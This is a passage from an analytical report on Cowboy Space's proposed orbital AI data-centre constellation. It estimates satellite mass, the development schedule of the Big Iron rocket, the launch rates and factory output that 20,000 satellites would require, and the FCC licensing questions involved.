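The mass per square metre is less certain than the heat. Turyshev allows 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including the structure and protection against punctures, which comes to 5 to 25 tons for his 2,500 square metres. If every panel emits from both faces, the panel area halves and the mass falls to about 2.5 to 12.5 tons. Forethought's panels are near the bottom of his range, at 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square metre with plumbing. That is plausible for a well-designed radiator, but Forethought acknowledges that nobody has flown one with this performance at the scale of an orbital data center.

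If panels this light work, using the rocket's skin saves very little weight. The skin would replace panels weighing 0.5 to 1.1 tons, but its tubing would weigh about 0.9 tons, based on steel tubes 1 cm across with walls 0.7 mm thick, which weigh about 160 grams per metre. The saving is larger if the company has to use heavier panels, because at 90 watts per kilogram the skin would replace about 2 tons of them.

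### The mass of the whole satellite

The table below adds the mass of the radiators to that of the other main parts. None of the masses come from Cowboy Space. The light case uses the favorable end of each estimated range. The heavy case uses the unfavorable end of the same range, so it is not a worst case.

| Part | Light case (tons) | Heavy case (tons) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five racks | 3.5 | 6.2 | 1.5 tons each on the ground, minus 54% or 17% |
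| Radiation shielding | 0.7 | 1.4 | 10 or 20 mm of aluminium around the racks |
| Solar array | 4.0 | 7.0 | Thin silicon blanket, as estimated above |
| Batteries | 0.2 | 0.2 | Chips pause during eclipses |
| Radiator panels | 2.5 | 5.2 | 910 kW at 360 or 175 W/kg |
| Coolant tubes on the skin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 km of steel tube |
| Empty upper stage, with engine | 5.0 | 10.0 | Assumed above from Falcon 9 |
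| Steering, electronics and lasers | 0.4 | 1.8 | Turyshev's ranges |
| Disposal propellant | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7% of the total |
| Total | 18.5 | 35.2 | |
| Total without the stage | 13.5 | 25.2 | |

The rack figure starts from Nvidia's previous generation of racks, which weigh about 1.4 tons each, and applies the reductions Forethought uses in its middle and optimistic cases for computing hardware built for space. The 5-ton figure for the stage would require a thinner skin than the 2 mm assumed above, because 390 square metres of 2 mm steel alone weighs about 6 tons. The engine accounts for perhaps 1 ton of the stage and would be dead weight for most of the satellite's life.

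To dispose of the satellite, its thrusters have to slow it by about 220 m per second, enough to bring the low point of an 850 km orbit down into the atmosphere. If they heat ammonia electrically and expel it at 3 km per second, they need ammonia equal to about 7% of the satellite's mass. Some of that ammonia could come from the cooling loop.

Big Iron's published capacity is just over 15 tons, which may or may not include the stage. If it doesn't, the satellite fits in the light case with about 1.5 tons to spare, but is 10 tons too heavy in the heavy case. If it does, the satellite is 3.5 tons too heavy even in the light case. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* gives the earlier range of 20 to 25 tons as the mass of each vehicle in orbit, which is enough for the light case but not the heavy one.

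The light case also needs several unproven parts to work at once. Replacing the radiator panels with ones that match NASA's ground-tested composite would add 7.6 tons and bring the total to about 26 tons, above the top of the earlier range. The table includes no margin for weight growth, although spacecraft usually get heavier during development. Turyshev allows 10 to 25% for this on everything except the array, batteries and radiators.

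Other estimates of the mass of a one-megawatt satellite are similar or higher. According to Data Center Frontier, Orbital Compute plans satellites of about 2 tons for 100 kilowatts, or 20 tons per megawatt, without a rocket stage attached. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 tons, partly because he assumes heavier solar arrays than the blanket assumed here. He includes a one-megawatt satellite only to show how the masses scale and expects real networks to use smaller ones.

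Cowboy Space could also put less computing on each satellite. The racks, array and radiators shrink roughly in proportion to power, but the stage does not. A 15-ton satellite, including its stage, could support about 0.7 megawatts with the light case's hardware, and a 25-ton satellite could support a little over half a megawatt with the heavy case's hardware.

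## Can the rocket fly by the end of 2028?

Big Iron is unlikely to fly by the end of 2028. By early December 2026, Cowboy Space had tested one part of its first-stage engine. It had about two years left to finish the engine, build both stages, equip a launch pad and get a launch license. The developers of the seven comparable rockets discussed below all missed their first announced launch dates by one to four years.

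### What the company has finished

Cowboy Space launched its first satellite, Reason-1, on October 1, 2026, in the month promised in Yaffe's June slides. The company had help from the manufacturer Apex, which worked on the satellite, and from SpaceX, which carried it on a rideshare flight.

In late October, Yaffe told Woodburn that the first attempt to beam power to the ground would probably come within weeks, and that testing had turned up "zero red flags". No result had appeared in news coverage by early December. A success would show that the company can aim a laser from orbit, which Stampede needs for its data links, but it would not be evidence about the rocket.

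Reason-2, the second satellite, will carry GPUs and process weather data for customers including the US weather agency NOAA. Its date has become vaguer: SpaceNews reported early 2027 in May, the June slides gave the first half of 2027, and Woodburn said only 2027 in October. According to the slides, the GPUs will run only part of the time, while engineers measure their performance and the effects of radiation. The mission therefore won't test whether a satellite can cool a full load of chips around the clock.

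The rocket work is less advanced. In October 2026 the company tested the combustion chamber of its first-stage engine, the Clydesdale, at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. About 30 people built and tested the chamber in 90 days, which is fast and suggests that the team can design, machine and test hardware without long waits for suppliers.

Other startups have reached this stage but never flown a rocket. NASA's *Stennis Space Center Helps Commercial Partner Launcher Reach Milestones* describes a similar firing by Launcher, a small rocket company that had already spent two years testing at Stennis. Its engine had 22,000 pounds of thrust, about a fourteenth of the Clydesdale's. The space station company Vast bought Launcher in 2023 and cancelled its rocket.

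### From a combustion chamber to a qualified engine

Methane and oxygen mix and burn in the chamber. In a chamber test, high-pressure tanks on the test stand can push the propellants in. A rocket's tanks are too thin to hold that pressure, so a flying engine needs turbopumps, which are pumps driven by a small, powerful turbine.

Each of the rocket's nine Clydesdale engines would need about 10 megawatts to drive its pumps, ten times as much power as the finished data center would use for its chips. The engine's 300,000 pounds of thrust equals about 1.33 million newtons. At an assumed exhaust speed of 3,000 m per second, it would burn about 440 kg of propellant every second (1.33 million ÷ 3,000), or roughly 0.53 cubic metres. Raising that flow to 130 times atmospheric pressure takes about 10 megawatts if the pumps are 70% efficient.

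Once the pumps work, engineers join them to the chamber and fire the whole engine, first for a few seconds and then for as long as a flight requires. They also have to show that it can throttle and restart, because the first stage must relight some of its engines to land. The upper stage needs an engine that works in a vacuum, usually a version of the same engine with a much larger nozzle.

The engineers then qualify the engine by freezing its design and running it harder and longer than any flight would. The RS-25, for example, which powers NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) Moon rocket, had flown on the space shuttle for thirty years, but new manufacturing methods still required new tests. Biz New Orleans' *NASA ‘Fires Up’ New RS-25 Rocket Engine Test Series* describes five firings of a development engine, followed by twelve of a certification engine. In one of the twelve, according to ExecutiveGov,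 the engine ran for 650 seconds at 113% power, although a flight needs only 500 seconds at 111%.

A new engine takes many more firings. NASA's *Powering Space Dreams* counts 2,344 tests of the shuttle's main engines at Stennis between 1975 and 2009. Cowboy Space needs far fewer, since its rocket won't carry people and the shuttle figure includes decades of routine checks on flight engines. But even a tenth as many between July 2027 and June 2028 would mean four or five firings a week.

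The June slides schedule a firing of the engine through a complete mission cycle for summer 2027. That leaves about 17 months until December 2028. Other companies have needed longer:

- Blue Origin first fired a complete BE-4 engine in October 2017, and the engine first flew in January 2024, more than six years later.
- Rocket Lab first fired its Archimedes engine in August 2024. In early 2026 it was aiming to fly the engine late that year, a gap of more than two years.
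- Stoke Space, a startup near Seattle, first fired its first-stage engine in June 2024 and now plans to fly it in early 2027.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Cowboy Space, because a full mission cycle is a later milestone than a first firing. The BE-4's first run lasted only three seconds. SpaceX once went from a full-length firing to flight in nine months, with the Merlin 1C in 2007 and 2008, but that engine was an upgrade of one that had already flown, and the Clydesdale is new.

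### Stage tests, a launch pad and a license

Engines that work individually can still fail when fired together, because they share tanks, pipes, electronics and hydraulics, and they shake and heat one another. Companies therefore normally clamp a whole stage down and fire it before flight. In January 2021, NASA planned to fire the SLS core stage for eight minutes, using four engines that had already flown on the shuttle. *NASA SLS Core Stage aborts high-stakes Green Run static fire* (Sloss, 2021) reports that the engines shut down after 67.7 seconds. A conservative limit on a hydraulic system had triggered the shutdown. The second attempt, in March, ran the full eight minutes (Clarksville Online, 2021).

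NASA lost only two months, but Big Iron's schedule may not have room for that delay. Its first stage would also have nine new engines and about 2.7 million pounds of thrust, compared with 1.6 million in the SLS test. The upper stage needs its own test campaign. It has to survive launch with five racks of electronics inside and then work as a satellite, and nobody has qualified a stage for that before.

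Cowboy Space also needs a launch pad, which it had yet to secure in June. The slides list this as a task for the following twelve months. Nexithon Technologies describes future sites called Trailheads with about four pads each, but the first flight needs only one pad. Building that pad could cost a large share of the company's money. SatNews reported alongside *Cowboy Space Built a Rocket Because It Couldn’t Find One* (2026) that the Pentagon had guaranteed a $150 million loan for Stoke's second pad in Florida. Woodburn writes that Cowboy Space designed Big Iron for existing infrastructure, so it may hope to adapt an old pad, which would be quicker and cheaper.

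The Federal Aviation Administration must license the launch. It examines where debris would fall if the rocket broke up and how much harm an explosion on the pad could do. By law it has 180 days to decide on a complete application, but the environmental review of a site can take much longer. The review for a Starship pad at Cape Canaveral took most of 2024 and 2025. Using an existing pad would shorten the review. The White House also ordered agencies in August 2025 to speed up launch approvals.

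Big Iron's propellants, liquid methane and liquid oxygen, can mix before they ignite, and engineers are still learning how violently the mixture explodes. NASA has been blowing up tanks of the two liquids at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to measure the blast. The results will affect how far Big Iron has to stand from other pads and buildings.

### How late comparable rockets have been

The table compares Big Iron with seven other rockets that can carry at least a few tons. The fifth column shows the time each developer took divided by the time it first promised, counting to the end of the promised year. For rockets that had not yet flown, it uses the last published target date, so the true figure may be higher.

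| Rocket | Announced | First promise | First flight, or target | Time taken ÷ time promised | Development cost | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | Sept 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 | 2.1 | About $300 million | Reached orbit |
| Ariane 6 (Europe) | Dec 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | 1.6 | About €4 billion | Reached orbit, last engine burn failed |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | Apr 2015 | 2019 | Jan 2024 | 1.9 | Up to $967 million from the Air Force, plus private money | Reached orbit |
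| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | Sept 2016 | 2020 | Jan 2025 | 2.0 | At least $2.5 billion planned | Reached orbit, booster lost |
| Neutron (Rocket Lab) | Mar 2021 | 2024 | Late 2026, as of early 2026 | At least 1.5 | About $360 million by end of 2025 | |
| Terran R (Relativity Space) | June 2021 | 2024 | Late 2026, as of 2025 | At least 1.6 | Company had raised over $1.3 billion by 2021 | |
| Nova (Stoke Space) | Oct 2023 | 2025 | Early 2027 | At least 1.6 | $1 billion raised in 2026 alone | |
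| Big Iron (Cowboy Space) | May 2026 | End of 2028 | | | $365 million raised for the whole company | |

Stoke is probably the closest match to Cowboy Space among the startups. An upgraded version of its Nova rocket should lift 15 tons to low orbit, and Stoke had worked on reusable rockets for about three years before it named Nova. The Nova target and funding come from *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026).

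Cowboy Space announced its rocket, Big Iron, in May 2026, 31 months before its target. If development took 1.5 times as long as planned, the smallest ratio in the table, Big Iron would first fly around April 2030. At the largest ratio, 2.1, it would first fly around October 2031.

These figures may make Big Iron's prospects look better than they are, because several of the other developers had a head start when they made their promises. SpaceX already had the Merlin engine when it announced Falcon 9, and Blue Origin had been working on the BE-4 for about five years when it announced New Glenn. Rocket Lab launched its small Electron rocket in 2017, only 34 months after unveiling it, but it had promised to fly in 2015. Electron also weighs only about 13 tons at liftoff, while Big Iron would weigh about 940 tons if its thrust is 1.3 times its weight.

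All four rockets in the table that had flown by 2025 reached orbit on their first flight, but this is weak evidence that Cowboy Space's rocket will too. Experienced launch companies built Ariane 6 and Vulcan, SpaceX had lost three Falcon 1 rockets before it flew Falcon 9, and Blue Origin had spent years flying a smaller rocket to the edge of space before it flew New Glenn.

Companies flying their first orbital rocket have done much worse. Between 2006 and 2025, nine private companies outside China made their first orbital launch attempt with a liquid-fuelled rocket. Blue Origin reached orbit, but SpaceX (with Falcon 1), Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL, Relativity and Isar did not. Five of those eight had reached orbit by the end of 2025, between 8 and 30 months after their first attempt, with a median of 13 months.

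Some companies never reached orbit. ABL lost its first rocket in 2023 and later left the launch business, one of the exits in Kulu's (2025) survey of small launch companies. Most of these rockets were much smaller than Big Iron and cheaper to lose. Cowboy Space would also lose a satellite full of GPUs if its first flight carried the real payload and failed.

### Money and staff

Cowboy Space had raised $365 million by June 2026, which is less than Falcon 9 cost to develop after adjusting for inflation. SpaceX spent $300 million on Falcon 9 before 2010, or about $450 million in today's money. It had separately spent about $90 million on Falcon 1, which gave it an engine. Cowboy Space's money also has to cover two test satellites, lasers, solar cell production and GPU testing. Data Center Frontier considers the company's $275 million round small for developing both a launch system and a megawatt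 satellite.

The company will almost certainly have to raise more money before its first launch. If it averages 300 employees until the end of 2028, at an assumed $350,000 a year each including overheads, they will cost about $220 million (300 × $350,000 × 2.1 years). A $150 million launch pad would bring the total to about $370 million, before any spending on steel, test stands or chips.

AST SpaceMobile, which builds satellites that connect directly to phones, is spending much more than Cowboy Space to meet a similar date. On November 6, 2026, it announced its own rocket, Blacklift, which it plans to start flying in 2028 (Wall, 2026, *AST SpaceMobile announces new 'Blacklift' rocket, targets 2028 launch debut*). It will pay the rocket company Firefly $1.3 billion: $800 million for a license to make Firefly's engines, $250 million for the engines of the first three rockets and $250 million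 for engineering help (Foust, 2026, *Rolling their own*).

AST expects to spend more than three times Cowboy Space's total funding on these three items alone. Its chief executive, Abel Avellan, argues that buying engines removes most of the usual development time, and AST plans to upgrade an existing pad in Virginia. If 2028 is possible only with those shortcuts, Cowboy Space's date is hard to believe, because it is developing its own engine. Foust writes that both companies "may be underestimating the task in front of them."

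Firefly's history supports him. It had raised $302 million by February 2023, according to Gizmodo, and had already put a small rocket into orbit. Its medium rocket, now called Eclipse, was still in development in November 2026.

Cowboy Space also has few employees. It had about 45 in June 2026, whereas SpaceX had about 160 in late 2005, soon after it announced Falcon 9, and about 1,100 when the rocket first flew. Cowboy Space is hiring quickly. *Cowboy Space Corporation*, a page on the job board of its investor a16z, listed 68 openings in late 2026, many of them in Kent, near Seattle. If it fills them all, it will have more than doubled its June staff.

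The openings included heads of avionics (the rocket's electronics), primary structures and analysis, and a senior engineer responsible for the first stage. Some of these may be new positions above people already doing the work. But a rocket's structure is one of the first things engineers have to settle, because the tanks determine the tooling. A new head of structures would have about two years to get it designed, built, tested and flown.

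### Why the company thinks it can go faster

The company's most direct answer to these doubts is Yaffe's statement to Woodburn that it was "almost a year ahead of schedule". The claim probably concerns the combustion chamber. If the whole engine program were almost a year ahead, the full firing planned for summer 2027 would have taken place around the time of the chamber test. An early chamber is still useful, because engineers can find problems such as unstable burning before they build the rest of the engine around it.

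The company has also chosen a conventional first stage. SpaceX has shown that a stage with nine engines can work and land, and it has built Starship from stainless steel with methane engines. Cowboy Space can copy these choices without years of research into which ones are practical. But it still has to test its own hardware, which takes up most of the development time, and its upper stage is far from conventional.

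It also helps that Cowboy Space has experienced people who know which tests matter and which suppliers are reliable. SpaceNews reports that Tyler Grinnell was director of launch operations at SpaceX and that Warren Lamont led engine and booster development at Blue Origin. But Blue Origin, with thousands of employees and funding from one of the world's richest people, took more than eight years to launch New Glenn after announcing it.

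Cowboy Space's legal disclosure is more cautious than its publicity. The June slides for the FCC describe rocket development as "an inherently high-risk endeavor involving complex engineering challenges" and warn that delays in engine testing, stage qualification or the launch site could hold up the data centers. All three steps still lay ahead in June, though the cautious tone itself means little because lawyers put warnings into most investor documents. According to Nexithon Technologies, Bhatt also said that a lot has to go right to meet the December 2028 date.

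The company could improve its chances with a simpler first flight, skipping the landing and launching a plain upper stage with a dummy payload instead of the data center. That would separate the rocket's problems from the satellite's and might save a year, but the flight would not deliver the working one-megawatt data center that Bhatt promised in May.

### When each milestone might come

Cowboy Space plans to reach several milestones in one flight. The estimates below give a separate date range for each milestone, assuming the company keeps raising money and sticks with its own rocket. The ranges are judgments, and each should have about a two-in-three chance of containing the real date.

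| Milestone | Company's target | Estimated range | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | December 2028 | 2030 to 2032 | About 5% |
| First orbit | Same flight | 2030 to 2033 | About 2% |
| First working one-megawatt data center | Same flight | 2032 to 2035 | Under 1% |
| Routine service | No date | 2034 to 2038 | Close to zero |

The range for the first launch is based on the April 2030 to October 2031 result above, with some extra time added because Cowboy Space has never built a rocket. None of the seven developers launched by the date it first promised. Adding one success and one failure to that record, a standard rule when there are no successes, gives a one in nine (11%) chance of meeting the 2028 date. A lower estimate of about 5% is justified because Cowboy Space has an unfinished engine, a small staff and no launch pad.

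The first launch has perhaps a 35% chance of reaching orbit. That is higher than the one-in-nine rate for new companies, because Cowboy Space has experienced engineers and can learn from earlier failures, but much lower than the perfect record in the table. If the first launch fails, the median wait of 13 months suggests the rocket would reach orbit about a year later.

A working data center would take longer, because once in orbit the satellite has to unfold its wings, shed its heat and keep five racks of GPUs running. The first few satellites will probably fall short on at least one of these, and the company may start with fewer chips to save weight. The estimate allows for two or three attempts after the first successful flight.

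Routine service here means customers can buy computing from several satellites at any time, and the company launches another satellite about every two months. SpaceX took four years from Falcon 9's first flight to reach that pace of six launches in a year, and Rocket Lab took about two years from Electron's first successful launch.

Recent rockets have struggled to get that far, even though Vulcan and New Glenn both reached orbit on their first attempt. Vulcan made its second flight in October 2024, but delays in the military's approval process still pushed two missions into 2025, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Advantage*. Foust reports that Vulcan failed in November 2026, on its first mission in nine months. New Glenn has been out of service since an explosion on its pad in May 2026, and on the flight before that, its upper stage left a satellite in too low an orbit.

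Big Iron also has perhaps an even chance of never launching. Cowboy Space could run out of money or decide to put its data centers on other companies' rockets. According to Yaffe's slides, the company would depend on those rockets if it failed to develop its own, and launches on them may be scarce and expensive.

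## How many launches would 20,000 satellites take?

Stampede would take 20,000 successful launches, because each Big Iron carries one satellite. Keeping the fleet at full size would then take about 4,000 launches a year, twelve times as many as the world attempted in 2025. If Big Iron first flies in 2031 and its launch rate grows as Falcon 9's did, Cowboy Space will have launched about 80 satellites by the end of 2040.

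### The launch rate

Launching 20,000 satellites within the FCC's usual nine years means about 2,220 launches a year, or six a day. But if each satellite works for five years, the estimate on the application form, the number in service would level off at about 11,100 (2,220 × 5), because from the sixth year each new satellite would replace a retired one. Keeping 20,000 in service would take 4,000 launches a year, or eleven a day.

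Longer-lived satellites would need fewer replacements, but their chips would keep failing. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses about 9% of its computing capacity each year to dead chips, radiation and mechanical faults. The last column below applies that loss each year to the remaining capacity.

| Working life | Launches a year to keep 20,000 in service | Launches a day | Computing left at the end |
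|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4,000 | 11 | 62% |
| 10 years | 2,000 | 5.5 | 39% |
| 15 years | 1,333 | 3.7 | 24% |

If each satellite lasted ten years, the company could fill the constellation in nine years at six launches a day, because none would retire before the last one arrived. But by then the oldest satellites would have lost more than half their computing capacity, and their remaining working chips would be nine years out of date.

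Failed launches would add to the total. Falcon 9 has lost a payload about once every 200 flights, counting one that burned on the pad. At 4,000 launches a year, the same rate would mean 20 losses a year. SpaceX took about two weeks to resume flights after Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, which was unusually quick. Twenty groundings of that length would stop Big Iron for 280 days a year. The rocket would have to be far more reliable than Falcon 9, or the company would have to keep launching while it investigated failures.

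### Launches so far

*Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages), compiled by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025, the most in any year. Of these, 321 reached orbit or came very close. SpaceNews, which left out Starship's test flights, counted 324, according to AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026). The 2025 total was 25% higher than the year before, but 2026 was on pace for only about 308 attempts, with 286 made by December 5.

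About 7,000 launches in history had reached orbit by late September 2026, and Stampede would need almost three times as many. Even suborbital launches, most of them small research rockets and missile tests, have never come near 4,000 a year. Their record is 1,123, in 1970, according to Jonathan's Space Pages.

The gap is even wider by mass. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* estimates that all the spacecraft launched in 2025 weighed a total of 2,700 tons. In the light case from the mass table above, a Stampede satellite weighs 13.5 tons without its rocket stage, so 4,000 of them would weigh 54,000 tons, 20 times the 2025 total.

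SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, 165 of them on Falcon 9, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. No other rocket has flown so often in a year, and SpaceX took fifteen years to reach that rate.

| Launches in a year | First year Falcon 9 passed this mark | Years after its first flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2017 (18 launches) | 7 |
| 50 | 2022 (60 launches) | 12 |
| 100 | 2024 (132 launches) | 14 |

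Falcon 9's launch rate may be near its peak. The blogger ckalitin (2025) predicted that the rate would level out as SpaceX moved its Starlink internet satellites, the main reason launches had increased, to Starship. The 2026 figures fit that prediction, with American companies making 121 launches by late September, a pace about a tenth below 2025.

### How fast Big Iron could grow

The table below projects the number of satellites Cowboy Space would launch at three rates of growth. It starts from either 2029, the first year of regular flights under the company's own target, or 2031, the middle of the range estimated above. It assumes that every launch succeeds.

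| Growth in launch rate | Start in 2029: by end of 2035 | Start in 2029: by end of 2040 | Start in 2031: by end of 2035 | Start in 2031: by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Falcon 9 | 28 | 133 | 13 | 77 |
| Two in the first year, doubling every 18 months | 83 | 870 | 31 | 340 |
| Two in the first year, doubling every year | 254 | 8,190 | 62 | 2,046 |

Cowboy Space would have a large supply of its own satellites to launch, an advantage SpaceX lacked at first. Starlink drove most of Falcon 9's recent growth. But a shortage of payloads didn't limit Falcon 9 in its early years, when customers often waited years for delayed launches. Even between 2020 and 2025, with Starlink to carry, Falcon 9's launch rate doubled only about every 22 months. Doubling every 18 months from the first flight would be remarkable, and doubling every year is included mainly to show what the plan would demand.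 With a 2031 start, doubling every year would mean 1,024 launches in 2040, three times the world's total for 2025, and Stampede would still be at a tenth of its full size.

Other companies' recent experience suggests that launch rates grow slowly. Analysys Mason's *The satellite launch bottleneck may soon leave operators stranded* notes that AST SpaceMobile was counting on a New Glenn launch every 30 days, although Blue Origin had launched only twice in 2025. According to The Space Review, the rocket failed on its third flight just as Blue Origin was planning to launch more often. Francesco Sgarbossa, sales director of the Italian rocket maker Avio, said that going from four launches a year to six "requires huge investments" (SmallSat News (2026)).

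If the rocket works at all, a reasonable estimate is that Cowboy Space will launch 50 to 350 satellites by the end of 2040. Some of the earliest would be out of service by then.

### Building the upper stages

Cowboy Space could reuse its first stages, but every launch would use up an upper stage, so its launch rate would be limited by how fast it can build upper stages. Falcon 9 also uses up an upper stage on each launch, so SpaceX needed 165 of them for its 2025 flights, or about one every 53 hours. Stampede at full size would need one every 2 hours and 12 minutes, which is 24 times that rate.

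Big Iron's upper stage would also be much harder to build than Falcon 9's. Besides tanks and an engine, workers would have to install five racks of GPUs, coolant loops, radiators, lasers and more than 4,000 square metres of folded solar array, then test the whole thing as a working satellite. If assembly and testing took 60 days, a factory building 11 a day would hold about 660 vehicles at any time. At 500 square metres each, they would need 330,000 square metres of floor, most of the area of Boeing's main building in Everett, Washington, one of the largest factories in the world.

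Airliners are a useful comparison for upper stages because both are large, complicated and built in series. Forethought puts Boeing's output of 737s at 38 to 42 a month. Cowboy Space would need 333 upper stages a month, about eight times as many. Boeing has built more than 12,000 of the airliners in almost sixty years.

First stages would need a smaller but still substantial factory. According to Forethought, a Falcon first stage is typically reused about 15 times, and the record is 33. At 16 flights each, 4,000 launches a year would wear out 250 first stages, which would have 2,250 engines in total. At 34 flights each, the company would need about 120 first stages a year.

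### Pads, launch times and fuel

SpaceX's fastest turnaround for a first stage is nine days. If Cowboy Space matched that every time, it would need about 100 first stages in rotation to launch eleven times a day. If each turnaround took a month, it would need about 330.

Launch pads would be a tighter limit. SpaceX used three pads for its 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025, an average of 55 each. At that rate, 4,000 launches would need 73 pads, or about 18 of Cowboy Space's planned four-pad Trailheads. According to The Journal of Space Commerce, a SpaceX sales executive said in March 2026 that launch sites and payload preparation, rather than rocket production, now limited the company's launches. Big Iron would avoid part of that problem because its payload would arrive already built into the rocket.

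The choice of orbit makes launch sites harder to share. A rocket has to lift off when the Earth's rotation carries its pad under the target orbit. For a dawn-dusk orbit, this happens at around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local solar time. The company could extend each launch window to about an hour by letting some satellites orbit slightly off the line between day and night, but those satellites would have more eclipses. Eleven launches a day from one stretch of coast would then mean five or six within an hour, twice a day. Each first stage would be landing at about the time the next rocket took off. Sites at different longitudes would spread the launches out, but each site needs a safe path over water toward one of the poles.

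Aircraft also have to stay clear of each launch and each returning stage. Launching in groups would help, because one airspace closure could cover several rockets, but airlines would have to fly around the same areas every morning and every evening. In November 2025, when a government shutdown stretched air traffic control, the Federal Aviation Administration limited commercial launches to between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. for about a week. A similar order would stop every evening launch to Stampede.

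Propellant is less of a problem. Big Iron would weigh an estimated 940 tons at liftoff, including about 850 tons of propellant, of which roughly 190 tons would be methane. Four thousand launches a year would burn about 760,000 tons of methane, less than 1% of what the United States exports as liquefied natural gas. They would also use about 7,200 tons of liquid oxygen a day, the output of several large industrial plants. The propellant would have to arrive by pipeline or be produced next to the pads, since delivering it in 20-ton tanker trucks would take more than 460 trips a day.

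### Supplying the GPUs

At five racks per satellite, the complete constellation would hold 100,000 racks with 7.2 million GPUs. Replacing a fifth of the satellites each year would take 20,000 racks, or 1.44 million GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He was using Nvidia's older counting method, which gives double the number used here, so the equivalent figure is 3 million. Stampede's replacement satellites would need almost half that many GPUs every year.

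A shortage of upper stages will probably limit the company before a shortage of chips does. Nvidia should be making many more GPUs by the time Big Iron could fly thousands of times a year, and a fleet of a few hundred satellites would need only a small share of them. Later satellites would also carry newer chips than Vera Rubin, and Yaffe's slides describe the satellite's computing hardware as "hardware agnostic".

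### How Starship compares

Starship could carry several Stampede payloads at once, and SpaceX intends to reuse both stages. Forethought puts Starship's capacity at about 150 tons when both stages return. A high polar orbit would reduce that to perhaps 100 tons, though this is a rough assumption. Without Big Iron's stage attached, the satellites in the mass table weigh 13.5 to 25.2 tons, so one Starship could lift three to seven of them if they fit inside. Keeping 20,000 in service would then take 570 to 1,330 Starship launches a year.

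That is still 3.5 to 8 times Falcon 9's record, but it would take far less manufacturing. In Forethought's slow scenario, 18 Starships, each flying every six days, make 1,095 launches a year. At the same pace, Stampede would need 10 to 22 Starships. If each upper stage lasted 25 flights, SpaceX would have to build 23 to 53 a year, whereas Cowboy Space would have to build 4,000.

Starship isn't ready for that either, though it made rapid progress in late 2026. Its first orbital mission, in September, lasted about three hours. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) describes the next flight, Starship's fifteenth, on November 13 and 14. The upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, stayed up for 22.5 hours and became the first to return from orbit to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had to drop the booster in the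 sea after a fuel-system alarm, so it has yet to recover both stages from the same orbital flight.

SpaceX planned the next Starship launch for December 16 at the earliest, 33 days after the previous one, which would be the shortest gap so far (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). By early December, SpaceX had not flown any Starship upper stage to orbit twice. Until it does, nobody will know how much repair the heat shield needs between flights, which will largely determine how often Starship can launch. SpaceX is preparing a pad in Florida and planning another site in Louisiana.

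SatNews argues that the strongest part of Cowboy Space's case is that nobody else's rockets could launch 20,000 satellites of this size. That is true of the rockets in regular service in 2026. But Big Iron would be starting from scratch, while Starship is several years ahead and has a design that avoids the upper-stage problem.

### What a smaller fleet would need

Cowboy Space doesn't need 20,000 satellites to start operating. The table shows how many launches fleets of different sizes would need each year if each satellite works for five years.

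| Satellites in service | Computing power | GPUs in orbit | Launches a year | New solar cells a year | Comparable launch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 MW | 3,600 | 2 | 2.6 MW | New Glenn in 2025 |
| 100 | 100 MW | 36,000 | 20 | 26 MW | Falcon 9 in 2018 |
| 1,000 | 1 GW | 360,000 | 200 | 260 MW | 1.2 times Falcon 9's record |
| 20,000 | 20 GW | 7.2 million | 4,000 | 5,200 MW | 24 times Falcon 9's record |

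A single satellite could work, but it would be in range of any one ground station for only about 10 minutes at a time, a few times a day. That suits long jobs whose results aren't needed right away. Ten satellites spaced evenly around one orbit would be close enough to relay data by laser, and one would fly near each pole about every 10 minutes. With a few stations in the Arctic and clear skies over at least one, the network could stay in contact with the ground most of the time.

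A fleet of ten satellites would need only one pad, and the solar cell machines Cowboy Space has bought could make more than enough cells for it if they produce 10 megawatts a year. A fleet of 100 would need a new satellite every 18 days and more than twice that output of cells. It would provide as much computing power as two of the 50 MW data centers in Yaffe's slides. If Big Iron first flew in 2031 and followed Falcon 9's history, the company would have 100 satellites working at once in about 2042.

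A fleet of 1,000 satellites would match one of the largest AI campuses on the ground, but no rocket has flown often enough to maintain it. Falcon 9 flew 479 times in the five years from 2021 to 2025. If each flight had carried one Stampede satellite, fewer than 500 would have been working at the end of 2025.

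## Can 20,000 satellites of this size be licensed and operated safely?

The FCC will probably license Stampede, because in November 2026 it approved a SpaceX constellation fifty times larger. Operating Stampede safely would be harder. Each satellite would have to avoid debris for years and then bring a steel rocket stage down over empty ocean. In its application, the company promised to follow the safety rules but gave few details.

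### What the company asked for

The FCC's authority over satellites comes from their use of radio, and Stampede would use very little. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) lists one band for sending commands to the satellites (28.6 to 29.1 GHz) and another for receiving their replies (18.8 to 19.3 GHz), under application SAT-LOA-20260323-00135. Both would back up the lasers. In Yaffe's June slides, Cowboy Space offers to use these bands without protection, so it would have to tolerate interference from other operators and cause none.

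Cowboy Space asked the FCC to waive seven rules. The three most important requests are to skip the processing round, the surety bond and the launch milestones. The FCC normally opens a processing round for an application like this, so that rivals can apply for the same frequencies and the whole group has to share them. The milestones are the six- and nine-year launch deadlines mentioned earlier, and the government collects the bond if a licensee misses one.

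In July 2026 the FCC adopted new rules, set out in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), that let companies choose whether to join a processing round. Companies that stay out post no bond and have longer to launch, but must work around other operators' use of the spectrum.

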